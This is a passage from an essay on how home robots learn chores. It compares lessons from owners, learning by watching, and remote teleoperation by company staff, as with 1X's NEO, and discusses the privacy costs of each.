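People can also be trained before they teach a robot. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) describes a program that draws arrows after each practice demonstration to show what the person did and what would have been correct. The training improved novices' teaching by 79% on average, and by 64% on skills it hadn't covered. The second figure matters more at home, because the program can draw the correct arrow only for skills it already has, and people don't need to teach a robot those skills.

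An owner may not have to teach like an expert. *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* followed 40 people through 200 sessions with a mobile robot. Experts and non-experts taught in different styles, but their style made no difference to how well the robot performed.

### Lessons from which the robot learns nothing

Pepper didn't learn from the students in Waterloo. When it cleaned another table at the end of each session, apparently to show its progress, it used one of three prepared movements, which an experimenter had picked to match how well the student had taught. This was a sensible way to study teachers, but in a home, a robot that only appeared to learn would waste its owner's time.

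Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, looked at this problem across 20 earlier papers. They sorted the robots by how often they updated what they had learned, and compared this with what their teachers could see. Teachers judged whether a robot was learning mostly by its behaviour. If it followed their hands with its gaze, they exaggerated their movements and changed their timing to help it, even when it wasn't learning.

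A robot that learns only after the lesson causes a milder version of the problem. A man teaching it to fold towels might fold the same flat towel five times because he can't tell that two demonstrations were enough. He might never show it a crumpled towel, which it will then fail to fold. Dallas and colleagues found that people gave repetitive demonstrations like these when robots trained only at the end. In one study they reviewed, the wait also made teaching slower and more mentally demanding. Having the robot ask questions or request particular demonstrations usually helped.

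Making the robot's learning visible also adds work, because people have to answer questions and label examples. Dallas and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a robot that hides how it learns is easier to teach but harder to understand. EgoAsk's results fit this, since its questions spared people from guessing what the robot lacked but didn't reduce their overall workload. Their review is preliminary and had no participants, so it can't show how many minutes a clearer robot would save. The easiest remedy is probably for the robot to try folding after the second towel, because a failed fold shows the man what to teach next.

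### Teaching and watching for equal time

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Train your robot in AR*, an exploratory study in which people freely taught a robot in a virtual kitchen, notes that little research covers repeated, unscripted teaching.

*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that should come closer to real life but has no results yet. People who care for older adults, from nurses and therapists to relatives and neighbours, will teach a pair of robot arms. None will have a background in robotics or computer science. They will teach in the Aware Home, a house that Georgia Tech uses for research, which is a realistic home but not their own.

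One group of participants will visit three times. On the first visit, they will try to divide up tasks and then watch videos of an expert dividing them up. On the second, they will teach set tasks with help from a language model, a headset and replays. On the third, they will choose their own tasks, and the system will ask them questions until their description is detailed enough to use. The other group will skip the first visit. The researchers will compare the two groups on how much of each task the robot completes, how well participants predict this, and how they rate workload, trust and usability.

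The third visit is the most interesting part, because an owner also has to decide what is worth teaching. The comparison between the groups will be harder to interpret, because the people who see the videos also get an extra session of practice. The researchers plan to adjust for the number of visits, but they may not be able to completely separate the effect of the videos from the effect of the extra practice.

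This study, the Waterloo study and the experiment with forks and soil all lacked a group in which people simply did their chores while a robot watched. They can show how to teach a robot better, but not whether letting it watch would have been a better use of the time.

A direct comparison could use one model of robot and a few chores that families do differently, such as laying the table and putting away the shopping. In some homes, the robot would watch the family do these chores as usual for 40 minutes. In others, the family would spend 40 minutes teaching the robot by demonstrating the chores themselves in front of the same cameras. If they guided the robot's arm instead, it would also get an exact record of the movements, and any advantage might come from that record rather than from the teaching.

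Comparing the two methods at equal time is slightly unfair to learning by watching, because the family would have done the chores anyway. A third group of robots should therefore watch for a month without lessons, which adds no work for the family. A fourth should watch for a month and then get ten minutes of spoken corrections.

All the robots would then work for three months, while the families logged every minute they spent supervising, correcting and clearing up. The best method would be the one that left families the most free time, after subtracting the time spent on lessons, with the chores done the way they like. With 64 homes in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups. That difference is a third of the effect that Moorman and colleagues found for both kinds of help. The fourth group seems the most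 likely to win, because the robot would already have learned most of what it can by watching, and the family would have to explain only the rest.

### Who teaches the robots on sale

Companies selling home robots have mostly had someone other than the owner do the teaching. 1X has said it will ship the first NEO robots to homes in 2026. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report on the robot, describes how an owner gets it to do a chore it doesn't know. She books a time with a 1X employee in the United States, then gives the employee access to the robot by voice or phone. The employee sees through the cameras in the robot's head and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. The recording helps train the model used by every NEO, and the company expects the robot to need less help with similar work next time. An owner with a headset can also steer the robot herself.

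This takes her much less effort than guiding an arm, but she still has to schedule the session, and the work may be slow. In an early press test in which a person steered NEO throughout, the robot took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

Remote staff can teach the robot a skill, but they don't know the family. One of 1X's examples is getting ready for dinner guests. An employee knows how to lay a table, but not that the owner's mother needs the chair nearest the door or that the good glasses stay in the cabinet. Unless the owner explains these things, the employee has to guess, and the robot learns those guesses.

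It is unclear how often owners will need this help. According to The Robot Report, NEO's jobs from the first day will include opening doors, fetching things and turning off lights. But according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, 1X had not specified which functions would work without a person at launch. Cooking is blocked at first, so the coffee lesson may have to wait. 1X has claimed in a press release that NEO is starting to learn on its own, using a model that lets it generate actions for countless situations. If that is true in people's homes, owners will need fewer of these sessions, though the robot still couldn't work out by itself which chair the mother needs.

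Figure relies more on recordings of people. Its robots completed 56% of their trials in unfamiliar homes, and Market Business News reports that a version trained without those recordings completed only 9%. Figure says it kept the rest of the training the same. These are the company's own results, but they are the best support so far for the idea that a family can get a useful robot without teaching it. The robots had already trained on the same kinds of chore elsewhere, so other people had done the work of teaching them, as Sunday Robotics' workers do when they record chores in sensor gloves.

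That leaves owners mostly with instructions. A NEO owner tells the robot, by voice or in an app, which chores to do and when. This takes very little time, but it is more like giving orders than like the lessons in the coffee example.

### What the cameras see

The main drawback of learning by watching is the family's loss of privacy. A robot that watches for 12 hours a day records 360 hours in a month, while ten 40-minute lessons add up to less than seven hours. People giving a lesson also know the camera is on and can put away their bank statements first. A robot that learns from ordinary life has to record when people aren't thinking about the camera, and it will also film babysitters and the children's friends, who never agreed to take part.

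Lessons can also reveal private information. Someone might tell the robot where she keeps her medicine, or that the house is empty on Thursdays, which a stranger would need many hours of video to find out. A short written record is less intrusive to make than a month of film but could be just as harmful if it leaked.

Remote teaching lets the person steering the robot see inside the home. 1X says that its staff can connect only with the owner's permission, that it blurs the people they see, and that lights on the robot's head change colour while someone is steering. The owner can also mark rooms as off limits to the robot. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and that a robot can't clean the bathroom if it isn't allowed in.

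Reports differ on whether NEO owners can refuse to share their data. SMARTmania says sharing is optional, although 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, speaks of a social contract in which people who buy a NEO in 2026 expect to provide data. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* says early buyers must accept data collection, but it is weaker evidence because it is an aggregator's summary. Buyers would need to check the purchase contract to be sure.

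Where a robot learns matters at least as much to privacy as how long its camera runs. A robot that learned a family's habits on its own computer and then deleted the video would intrude less than one that sent a single lesson to its maker. Moorman and colleagues name the risk of exposing private information as one drawback of collecting training data from homes on a large scale. They suggest having owners teach their own robots instead, but this would protect privacy only if the lessons stayed in the house.

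A family could also have the robot watch only when someone switches its camera on. This would keep the babysitter and most of the family's private life off camera, but someone would have to remember to switch it on. That person may also start demonstrating the chore for the robot instead of doing it as usual, which is a form of instruction.
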